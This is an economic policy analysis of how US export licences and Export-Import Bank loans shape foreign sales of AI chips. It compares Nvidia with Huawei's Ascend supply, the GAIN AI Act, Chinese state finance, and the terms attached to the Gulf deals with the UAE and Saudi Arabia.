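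The effect of public finance on sales also depends on the seller. In the model that Matray and colleagues use, an exporter with easy access to credit profits from cheap public finance but sells no more than before. Nvidia has ample working capital, but a small American firm that supplies cooling equipment or software to the same project may well be short of it, and the evidence for a large multiplier comes from such firms. EXIM might therefore add more exports by insuring the cooling firm's unpaid invoices than by financing the chips.

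### When the chips are sold out

All of this assumes that the seller can supply more chips. If Nvidia already has buyers for all the newest chips it can make this year, a loan that brings in another buyer does not increase the number sold. The table shows what happens when EXIM finances a foreign purchase of 2,000 chips.

| | Buyer would have bought anyway | Buyer could not have bought |
|---|---|---|
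| **Chips are plentiful** | Sales stay the same, and the buyer pays less | The seller sells 2,000 more chips |
| **Chips are sold out** | Sales stay the same, and the buyer pays less | This buyer gets 2,000 chips, and others get 2,000 fewer or wait longer |

Export statistics can be misleading in the bottom right case. If the customer who loses out is American, exports rise by 2,000 chips and the loan looks fully additional, but Nvidia's output and the work it provides stay the same. Studies that measure exports, like most of those above, would count this as a success. If the customer who loses out is Japanese, exports don't change either.

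A chipmaker with more demand than it can meet already has a reason to order more from TSMC, so a few subsidised sales add very little incentive to increase output, even in the longer run.

The shortage varies by chip model. Reportedly, 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, which suggests that supply of an older model can far exceed what buyers are able to take. The shortage argument is probably strongest for Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and weakest for the kind of chip a hospital or small university could use.

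EXIM is also too small to shift many chips from American to foreign buyers. If everything it approved in the 2025 fiscal year had gone to AI, that would have equalled 1.3% of what America's five largest builders of AI infrastructure had committed for 2026. American buyers would hardly notice the difference, though they might if a few very large deals for the newest chips fell in the same quarter.

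### Chipmakers as lenders

The seller can also finance the buyer, which is called vendor finance. A chipmaker might lease chips to a customer, invest in it, guarantee its bank loan or let it pay over three years. A public loan that replaces such an offer does not create an additional sale.

A chipmaker with unsold chips should be willing to lend to buyers whom no bank would accept, because it loses less if they default. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000 to make, and the buyer pays 15% up front, or $4,500, and then goes bankrupt. A bank that lent the remaining $25,500 loses that amount, less whatever the used chip fetches. If the chipmaker had made the loan instead, and the chip would otherwise have gone unsold, it would lose only $5,500, the production cost minus the up-front payment.

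The calculation changes when chips are sold out, because the chipmaker could have sold the same chip to someone else for $30,000 in cash. The bankruptcy then costs it $25,500, the same amount the bank would lose. The chipmaker might still lend for strategic reasons. Amazon, Microsoft and Google make their own AI chips, according to a picture caption in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, and Nvidia has an interest in building up customers that don't make their own.

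EXIM has less room to add sales than its supporters tend to assume. The chipmaker has good reason to finance risky buyers itself when chips are plentiful, and when they are scarce, a new buyer mostly takes chips from another one. EXIM has its best chance of adding a sale when chips are available but the chipmaker still won't lend, perhaps because it can't judge how likely a coup is or because the loan would run past the chip's useful life.

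### American buyers first

If exports do take chips from American buyers, paying for those exports with public money seems perverse. Worry about American supply was the basis for the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, a bill sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. According to Mondaq, a chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it did not expect the export to create one. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the chipmaker also could not have offered foreign buyers a better price.

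Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act described the reach of its certificate differently. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, presents it as a condition on sales to "countries of concern", a group that includes China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, described it as closer to the Biden administration's diffusion rule and complained that the bill also covered older chips (*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*). The difference matters more now because, if the certificate had applied to every licence application, BIS's November 2026 rule would have extended it to Malaysia, Thailand and the other newly added countries.

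The bill could change who gets the chips, because chipmakers may not raise prices enough to end the shortage. They would then have to choose among buyers, and might sell some chips to China to keep a foothold there or to avoid depending on a few American cloud companies. If prices did rise that far, American buyers who wanted the chips more could get them by paying more, without a law.

But a certificate is a blunt way of dealing with this. The newest chips may have an American backlog for years, so the requirement would amount to an export ban on them, while for chips with no backlog it would only add paperwork. Such a ban might be good policy towards China, but then the American backlog is a strange reason for it, because Congress would presumably still want the ban after the backlog cleared.

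The Senate passed the bill on 9 October 2025 as part of the annual defence act, but the House version left it out. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had urged senators to drop it, and the administration worried that it would hinder global sales of American chips and recent deals with China (Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) was reporting that the bill would be left out of the final text, and it was. Eastland describes a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House.

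Banks followed up in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, whether or not Americans are waiting for them. It also includes provisions against Chinese AI companies using such chips remotely. By July it was heading for the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the final version, which Congress had yet to pass. At a hearing that week Jensen Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" a year earlier, which Huang said he did not recall.

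No law gives American buyers priority for AI chips. The closest thing is BIS's condition that H200 sales to China must not delay American orders, and Nvidia has stopped those sales.

### Where a public loan could matter

The EXIM studies suggest that government finance is most likely to create new sales in poorer countries. A private bank that wants to lend in a country with weak courts has to learn how the courts work, find a local partner and expect a long fight if the borrower stops paying. Matray and colleagues argue that these costs leave few banks in the market, and that those banks lend less and charge more than they would with more competition. EXIM has an advantage because it can consult American embassies about local conditions and turn a private debt into a claim between governments, which is harder for the debtor's country to ignore.

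Small public projects have a related problem. Suppose it costs a bank $500,000 to investigate a borrower in an unfamiliar country. That is 0.1% of a $500 million loan, but 5% of a $10 million loan for a university's computing centre, which could use up the whole profit even if the government that owns the university is able to repay. EXIM's $66 million guarantee for a data centre in Côte d'Ivoire looks more like this case than the Gulf projects do, but it is not publicly known whether a private bank would have lent without it.

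Long repayment periods are a more doubtful reason for public lending. Private banks often avoid ten-year loans in poorer countries, so a ten-year public loan is quite likely to be additional. But a ten-year loan for chips is also quite likely to go bad, because the chips lose their value long before the buyer has repaid it. EXIM could reasonably lend for longer on the cooling and power equipment than on the chips in the same building.

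Political risk may be the clearest case of government finance creating sales. According to Matray and colleagues, EXIM insures exporters against wars, political crises and other events that private policies exclude. A chipmaker can judge whether a customer has a sound business, but it has no special knowledge of whether the customer's government will freeze foreign payments. If EXIM insured that one risk, the chipmaker or a private bank might finance the sale and bear the other risks.

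In all of these cases EXIM needs a borrower that private lenders refuse but that will repay, and there may not be many. Some of the buyers that banks refuse are bad risks. The 2% limit on EXIM's default rate also pushes it towards safe customers, who are the most likely to have bought anyway.

### Fixing a quantity and changing a price

A distinction from economics helps explain why licences and loans go wrong in different ways. A government can control how much people buy, or it can change the price and let them decide how much to buy. Martin Weitzman set out the theory in 1974. Whether the government controls the quantity or the price, it cannot be sure of the other.

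Licences control how many chips can be exported. BIS can allow Qatar 300,000 chips or cap H200 shipments to China at half of American volumes. A limit has no effect if it is higher than what buyers want or can get, which is more or less what happened with the H200, since Beijing let in so few. If the limit is lower, chips become more valuable in the importing country and smuggling becomes more profitable.

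EXIM can offer a loan equivalent to a 4% discount, but it cannot control how many more chips that will sell. If buyers respond by buying 4% more, a $500 million market grows by $20 million, which is about what the discount cost. If chips are sold out, the market does not grow. If the chipmaker knows about the loan, it may raise its price and keep part of the subsidy.

Weitzman's advice was roughly to choose the instrument according to which mistake does more harm. A few thousand extra chips in a Chinese military laboratory could matter a great deal, so a government that worries about them should control the number directly. The exact number matters much less in a sales campaign, where an error of a few thousand chips in Indonesia is tolerable, at least if the chips stay there.

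Unnecessary loans are also harder to notice than wrongly refused licences. When BIS refuses a harmless buyer, the buyer and the American company that lost the sale both complain. When EXIM lends to a buyer who would have paid anyway, nobody complains. The buyer repays on time, which lowers the default rate, and the budget may even show a profit. EXIM could learn more by checking, a year or two later, how many of the applicants it turned down bought the chips without its help.

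## Do licences push other countries towards Chinese suppliers?

A licence requirement or a loan can also change whose chips a buyer chooses. Nvidia and American officials argue that a country that cannot get American chips, or must wait too long for them, will buy Chinese ones and stay with them. The American government fears that China will dominate AI data centres as it did telecommunications, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, was the most influential corporate voice on chip policy. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) says his lobbying helped reverse the Trump administration's 2025 ban on chip sales to China.

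The argument holds only if a Chinese alternative exists, its maker can deliver it in volume, it does the buyer's work well enough, and it is expensive to switch away from. If only the last condition fails, the United States loses a sale but can compete for the next one.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. In 2025 Huawei offered a couple of thousand of them to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better 910C. By August 2026, after more than a year of trying, Huawei had no confirmed sale, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

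Huawei's offers improved in 2026. In August it bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months, with 1,408 of its newest Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips for running them. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia was leaning in September towards the Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government cloud, but had not announced a decision.

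Since 30 November, foreign customers have also been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950 chips from Huawei Cloud, as TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports. A customer can try Chinese chips without buying any and stop renting if dissatisfied.

### Huawei's shortage

Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand in China. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Huawei therefore had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He added that Huawei supplied limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them.

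Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which would still fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Each performs about a quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as an Nvidia H100, so the year's output would equal about 380,000 H100s. The United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar alone. If those are all Nvidia B300s, Huawei would need about 2 million Ascend 950s to match them, almost three years of production at its 2026 target.

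Huawei cannot replace Nvidia in the Gulf, but it could supply a dozen governments that each want a small national cluster. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid have, by the score that BIS uses, at most the computing power of 300 B300s, which fit in about four Nvidia racks. Ten orders of that size would take about 20,000 chips, less than 3% of the 950PR target. A completed sale in Egypt would also show other governments that Huawei can deliver.

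The shortage may not last, because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of the 950PR, has been trying to increase its advanced production fivefold in two years. But SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does, and Huawei is also short of fast memory.

### What the chips can do

Buyers have little reason to choose an Ascend to train a leading model, but they might choose one to run a finished model, because memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can produce answers and the gap in bandwidth is much smaller. The memory figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and the computing power is calculated from each chip's speed and precision.

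| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 3.4 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT (early 2027) | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |

Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at twice this computing power, apparently because it counts a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. That makes the Ascends look worse than they are. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 960DT will have about the same computing power as an H200 and more memory bandwidth than a B300, but the figures for future Ascends are Huawei's own projections.

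Even in China, the Ascend is not yet proven for training. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training models on the 950DT only in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Nvidia still earned $7.9 billion from companies headquartered in China in the quarter to 26 July 2026, Observer reports, while Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in the whole year. Nvidia's figure may include products other than AI chips, but it would be hard to explain if Chinese companies considered the Ascend an equal substitute.

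Ascends also use more electricity for the same work, and Tom's Hardware expects this to make large Huawei systems much less attractive wherever buyers can get AMD or Nvidia chips. The extra electricity use matters in Egypt, for example, where an executive at the company eFinance called getting power to the right plots of land "the one unlock the sector needs", according to EnterpriseAM's *A consortium is forming to take an equity stake* (2026).

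Chinese AI models make Huawei's hardware more useful. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a free model tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to prepare its systems, but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Alper and Nellis reported that some AI advocates take this as a sign that China wants influence over both hardware and software. But DeepSeek published the model in standard formats that also work with Nvidia's software, so a government can use a Chinese model without Chinese chips.

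### What countries have bought

Security analysts who favour strict controls reply that China cannot yet export at scale, and that most demand is for American chips whatever the rules. So far, buyers' choices mostly support this view.

| Region | Chinese offers | American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | A couple of thousand Ascends in 2025, with no confirmed sale | Up to 300,000 chips for Qatar, and large Saudi projects with Amazon and xAI |
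| South-East Asia | Ascend 910C under consideration for Malaysia's government cloud | Already in most large data centres, and a US offer of $50 million towards the same cloud |
| Africa | A bid of 2,008 Ascends in Egypt | A plan for 12,000 processors in five countries, with Nvidia's backing |
| Latin America | Huawei considering Ascend deployment in June 2026 | No licence needed in Brazil until November 2026 |

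The Gulf is the best place to test whether licences push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, because buyers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have needed American licences since 2023. If delay and uncertainty had that effect, Huawei should have sold chips there first. Instead, the Saudi AI company Humain has a $5 billion project with Amazon's cloud business and a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026).

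Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei in September 2026 even though a Malaysian company could still buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The government wanted to keep classified and personal data out of reach of foreign laws, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Licensing may have played some part, since the diffusion rule would have capped Malaysia's imports and officials had reason to expect new limits. A country that wants control over its data may also dislike a supplier whose government can stop shipments. Xu gave the same reason for China's pursuit of its own chips, saying China could not let others decide whether to sell to it.

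Neither case settles the question. Gulf buyers eventually got American chips, so nobody knows what they would have done after a firm refusal, and Huawei had few chips to sell them. The new licence requirement for Malaysia is only weeks old. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the country's second finance minister has said Malaysia "will comply" with the rules.

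Most of the business that the new rule threatens in Malaysia would not go to Huawei. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Many of those customers are there for Nvidia's best chips, and they don't need to go to Johor to use Huawei's Ascend chips.

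The larger plan in Africa is to use American chips. Cassava Technologies, an African company, wants to install 12,000 AI processors in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026) puts the cost at up to $720 million, or about $60,000 a processor including the infrastructure. Cassava has not yet spent that money, so the plan shows what it would like to buy rather than what it can afford.

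In June, Huawei was only considering whether to deploy its Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). A buyer there whose supplier was refused a licence would have found it hard to switch to them.

### How hard it is to leave

At present, the difficulty of switching suppliers mostly protects Nvidia. The America First Policy Institute points out that PyTorch, the most popular programming library for machine learning, runs on Nvidia's CUDA. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt its software to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. American officials worry that a Chinese system could one day keep customers in the same way.

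The institute cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which made models from DeepSeek and Alibaba the default on its phones in 2025. The institute concludes that more than 40% of African smartphone users now default to Chinese models, but it seems to assume that people with older Transsion phones have the new software too. The default model on a phone is also weak evidence of which chips data centres use, since the same model can run on American chips.

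How much a government loses by leaving Huawei depends on what it uses the chips for. A government that trains its own models and writes its own tools for Huawei's Ascend chips would have to redo much of that work, while one that only runs a downloaded model as a chatbot could probably switch without much trouble. Both will need new chips within about five years, which gives American sellers another chance. Contracts for related services could last longer, especially if the same supplier also runs the cloud software, trains the staff and connects the system to government databases.

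### How Chinese state finance works

Chinese state institutions can lend to a foreign buyer, lend to the Chinese seller, or insure another lender's loan. The Export-Import Bank of China makes cheap loans to foreign governments and state companies, usually on condition that they buy mainly from Chinese firms. China Development Bank lends on more commercial terms to foreign buyers and Chinese companies expanding abroad. Sinosure, the state export insurer, covers commercial banks against default so that they will lend in places they would otherwise avoid. The lending bank often pays the Chinese supplier directly, and the foreign customer repays the bank over many years.

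This finance was part of Huawei's rise in telecommunications. China Development Bank agreed a $10 billion credit line to support Huawei's overseas business in 2004 and increased it to $30 billion in 2009. A telephone company in a poor country could then get equipment and the loan to pay for it in one deal. Since 2015 Beijing has promoted technology projects abroad as the Digital Silk Road.

Because China is outside the OECD agreement on export credit, its banks can offer much more generous loans. Suppose a Chinese state bank lent the Malaysian data-centre company from the earlier example all $500 million at 3%, repaid over ten years. If private banks charged 8%, the loan would be worth about $103 million to the company, equivalent to a 21% discount. EXIM's five-year loan at 6.26% was worth $19 million.

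EXIM could match the Chinese offer, but at a US Treasury borrowing rate of 4.25%, it would lose about $29 million on the loan even if the company repaid in full and on time. That is more than Congress gave it for such losses in 2026.

Cheap credit helped Huawei sell a lot of telecom equipment because the company could make as much as its customers ordered. It does much less for AI chips, which Huawei cannot make enough of at home. If Huawei's chip output rises faster than Chinese demand, state credit could quickly become important, because the banks already know how to finance Huawei's equipment sales abroad.

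### Ethiopia's two telephone networks

Chinese finance did not stop Ethiopia from dismissing a Chinese supplier, although replacing a network was expensive. Ethio telecom, the state telephone company, hired Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, to expand its network, a project listed in AidData's database of Chinese-financed projects. Huawei's half started without known disputes. ZTE refused to replace an old network in the capital, Addis Ababa, unless it received another $150 million, and the government eventually ended ZTE's contract.

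Ethiopia then opened the market to a second operator, and in May 2021 it awarded a licence to a group that included Britain's Vodafone, Kenya's Safaricom and South Africa's Vodacom. The DFC had agreed to lend the group up to $500 million for the licence and the network, and spoke of improving connections through "trusted technology", according to Developing Telecoms' *US bets $500M on Vodafone consortium in Ethiopia*.

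The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region held up the loan almost at once. TechCentral's *US sanctions complicate Vodafone consortium’s Ethiopia entry* (2021) reported that the DFC had paused its investments in the country by the time the group won the licence. In October 2021 the DFC was still considering the conflict before releasing any money, according to Telecompaper's *US DFC delays USD 500 mln loan for Safaricom's Ethiopian entry* (2021). NorvanReports' *US sanction waiver saves Safaricom Ethiopia deal* reports that the DFC received special approval to fund the group despite American sanctions, but the DFC apparently never paid out the loan.

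The group built its network anyway. It paid $850 million for the licence and launched on 6 October 2022. In June 2023 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in companies, announced $157.4 million of equity and a $100 million loan (IFC (2023)). Talks with the DFC stopped when that deal came through, according to The EastAfrican's *IFC injects $257m in Safaricom Ethiopia*. Another World Bank agency, MIGA, insured the owners' investment.

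The project therefore did not need the American loan, although the money that replaced it came partly from other public sources. The full $500 million would have covered only about 6% of the $8 billion that MIGA's *Safaricom Telecommunications Ethiopia* estimates the network will cost over ten years. Washington also lost any influence the loan might have given it over the choice of equipment. An agency that answers to the US government may often have to withhold finance from countries at war or under sanctions, and some of those are countries where private lenders are scarce and a Chinese loan is most tempting.

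The telecom precedent also applies less well to AI chips because the United States has the dominant supplier, whereas it had no large maker of mobile network equipment to offer in place of Huawei.

### Where a loan could hold the market

Egypt comes closest to the case that American officials describe. It has only 15 to 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and developers have announced several hundred more but committed to about 20. A 20-megawatt AI data centre costs at least $600 million. According to PwC's senior partner in Egypt, quoted by EnterpriseAM, local banks can lend Egyptian pounds for the building, but the dollars for imported equipment have to come from export credit agencies or development lenders. American chips for Egypt also need a licence, but getting one would not provide the dollars to buy them.

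A project there could still struggle to repay an American loan. The PwC partner warned against borrowing dollars to build something that earns pounds, and another speaker thought weak local demand was probably the biggest barrier. One developer hoped to sell the computing power to Europe and the United States, which would bring in dollars if it found customers.

A loan might not match what Huawei offered, either. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese company under US sanctions. They proposed systems to recognise vehicles and people using Egypt's population database, according to 최's *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. If the Egyptian government mainly wants surveillance, cheaper Nvidia chips will not be enough to win the contract, and Washington would have to decide whether to finance the surveillance systems too.

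Washington's offer of $50 million will probably not decide which chips Malaysia buys. The offer, announced two days after BIS made its new licence rule public, is about a tenth of the budget for Malaysia's government cloud, and Malaysia keeps control of what it buys. If Malaysia chooses American chips, nobody will be able to tell whether the money, the earlier American warnings about Huawei or the quality of the chips persuaded it.

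No Chinese seller is competing to supply most of the chips that countries want to buy. Huawei cannot fill an order as large as the Gulf's, had not decided in June whether to deploy Ascends in Latin America, and has little to offer a Malaysian data centre whose Chinese customers want Nvidia. In those places a subsidised loan would mostly make American chips cheaper for buyers who would have chosen them anyway. Before EXIM lends to keep Huawei out of a market, it could usefully check that a Chinese lender has made an offer.

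## What can each instrument make a buyer agree to?

Washington can ask a chip buyer for more than money. It has asked foreign companies to guard their buildings and screen their customers, and it wants two Emirati companies to become American. It can attach such terms to an export licence or a public loan, but the two bind a buyer in different ways and for different lengths of time.

### Terms in a licence

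A licence allows named goods to go to a named user for a stated purpose. This limits resale, because if a data centre passes its chips to another company, that transfer may need its own licence. BIS can add further conditions, some of which have little to do with the buyer. Under the January rule in the Federal Register (2026), for example, the seller of H200s bound for China must certify that the order will not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

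BIS set some of its broadest terms for the data-centre authorisation that it abolished in November 2026. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, an operator needed a credible plan or a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, and of respecting human rights. It also could not have ties to military users, as the export rules define them.

BIS and federal prosecutors enforce these terms with fines, prison sentences and bans on buying American goods. The controls also cover software and technology associated with the chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so a blacklisted data centre may struggle to maintain the chips it has.

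The duties don't end on delivery. Under the November rule, an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer years later needs permission for chips it already owns. But Washington's bargaining power depends on whether the buyer still wants the next shipment. AI chips age so quickly that a data centre competing for customers will usually want more within a few years.

### Terms in a loan

A lender's contract requires the borrower to make promises, called covenants, such as sending in accounts every quarter or not selling the equipment. The contract also lists events of default, which allow the lender to stop paying out, demand the whole debt at once or seize the equipment. Katten recommends making it an event of default to have a forbidden customer. It also advises data-centre owners to ban resale and restricted use in their customer contracts, and to reserve the right to audit customers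 and cut them off.

Breaking a loan covenant carries no prison sentence, so the lender has to enforce it, in court if necessary, and may not want to. Calling in a loan can bankrupt the borrower and leave the lender with ageing chips worth less than the debt. EXIM has another reason to hesitate, because it has to keep its default rate within a 2% limit. If EXIM has guaranteed a bank's loan, the bank has less reason to police the terms, since EXIM will cover its losses. And if the borrower has a Chinese customer who pays on time, that makes the loan safer for the lender.

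A lender has the most influence before it pays out the loan. It can, for instance, release money for 500 chips at a time and inspect the building before each batch. After the last batch, its influence shrinks with every repayment. The Malaysian company's five-year, $425 million EXIM loan had an interest rate of 6.26% when private banks charged 8%, a difference worth about $19 million to the company. If EXIM called in the loan and a private bank replaced it, the company would lose only what was left of that benefit.

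| Repayments made | Still owed ($m) | Cost of losing the loan if a bank replaces it at 8% ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 425 | 19 |
| 1 | 340 | 13 |
| 2 | 255 | 8 |
| 3 | 170 | 4 |
| 4 | 85 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If a Chinese customer offered $15 million a year above the market rent, two years of the extra rent would outweigh the entire benefit of the loan, so the export rules would have to deter the company from accepting. The threat of losing the loan is much stronger if no bank will replace it, because the company must then raise the whole amount in the middle column. Other lenders' contracts may also treat a default to EXIM as a default on their own loans.

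The lender's hold weakens as the loan is repaid, but this matters less for AI chips because the chips also become less of a concern as they lose value. A cluster that loses 30% of its value each year is worth about a third of its original price after three years, when 40% of the loan is outstanding. The lender's hold and the chips' importance therefore decline at roughly the same rate, unless the buyer repays early to escape the terms.

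| | Export licence | Public loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical terms** | Named user and use, security standards, customer checks, reports to BIS | Regular accounts, no sale of the equipment, audits, payment in stages |
| **Who enforces them** | BIS and federal prosecutors | The lender, under the contract |
| **After a breach** | Fines, prison, no more American goods | Payments stop, the whole debt falls due, the lender takes the equipment |
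| **How long they last** | As long as the chips are under US controls | Until the borrower repays |

### What the Gulf states promised

Washington's best chance to use licences as bargaining power has been with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both want very large numbers of chips and can pay for them, and exporters have needed a licence to sell to them since 2023.

Emirati officials, led by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, began pressing the Biden administration for chips in its last two years. Sheikh Tahnoon is the national security adviser and controls G42, the country's main AI company. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, G42 was preparing a deal with Microsoft when it is believed to have agreed with the US government to give up its dealings with China in exchange for American technology. If so, Washington won one of its most useful concessions before it approved any of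 the large shipments.

In May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the Emirates presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its core is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The chips took another six months to win approval. On 19 November 2025, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company.

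Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reported that the Emirati approval depended on security assurances and on a set of safeguards that officials call a Regulated Technology Environment. The first chips arrived almost six months later. The Emirati ambassador announced their delivery on 8 May 2026 and said his country was "not hedging", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Saudi Arabia seems to have received some of its chips sooner. Humain had led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, an American video company, and in February Luma's head expected to start using Saudi computing power within weeks, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*.

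Washington approved far fewer chips than the buyers wanted. On the day it was approved for 35,000 chips, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000, and it later put its needs at 400,000 over four years. The approval covered between 6% and 9% of those totals. G42's share was similar, judging by a plan Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 for about 27,000 chips using up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, Stargate UAE alone would hold around 320,000 chips, nine times G42's approval. Intentionally or not, the approvals gave both companies enough chips to begin building but left them needing further approvals from Washington to finish.

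The Emirates have promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would be roughly a quarter of Emirati economic output every year, which is hard to believe. According to the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), they already had over $1 trillion of American investments, so they would presumably have invested a good deal more without any chips. Additionality is therefore as much of a problem for promises as for loans. BIS also cannot fine a country for investing less than it promised, although it could be slower with the next approval.

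The security promises are probably worth more than the pledges to invest. Some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to satisfy American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and Morgan Lewis expects these systems to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region. A licence condition on security also has legal force, which an investment pledge does not.

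### The July 2026 concession

On 10 July 2026, BIS gave up much of its leverage over the Emirates. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence, as can G42, its cloud business Core42 and the American companies on the approved list. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

The Emirates had fought alongside the United States against Iran, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, presents the easing as the reward, and BIS's explanation also mentions the war. The change had little to do with how well the Emirates had kept their security promises. According to the same report, four days before Trump's second inauguration,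 Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

A government can trade away a licence requirement only once. Washington relaxed the requirement in return for military help, so it can no longer use it to get better security from the Emirati armed forces. Restrictions on forbidden uses and users still apply, but exporters no longer have to go to BIS before each shipment. BIS expects the wider package of concessions to save about 50 licence applications a year, so it will also have about 50 fewer chances to ask questions.

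BIS kept some hold over G42 by setting an expiry date. By 6 April 2027, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. According to the Journal's sources, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. A bank would be unlikely to get a borrower to change nationality. But the rule does not define a US company, as Morgan Lewis points out. American majority owners and managers would put G42 well within reach of American prosecutors, while a new holding company in Delaware would change much less.

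The procedure for joining the list is more political than ordinary licensing. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no formal role.

Saudi Arabia has no such list, so Humain's suppliers still need licences. Humain's October plan starts with 14 megawatts in late 2026, or about 4,500 chips at the rate above. The rest should follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Gulf governments also have to worry about American politics. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, for what turned out to be 11 days, Hancock reported concern in the region that Washington might become more reluctant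 to approve chip exports.

Some of the waiting came from the licensing process rather than hard bargaining. Before July, Microsoft and OpenAI also needed licences for their planned Emirati data centres, and the Journal describes the process as laborious and frequently delayed.

### Why a loan would buy little in the Gulf

Suppose the 35,000 chips for Humain cost $50,000 each, or $1.75 billion in total. On the terms of the Malaysian example, an EXIM loan would be worth about $65 million if private banks charged Humain 8%. But Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, so the company can probably borrow for less than EXIM's 6.26%, in which case the loan would be worth nothing to it. Even $65 million would not persuade a state to give up its Chinese partners or change the ownership of its leading AI company.

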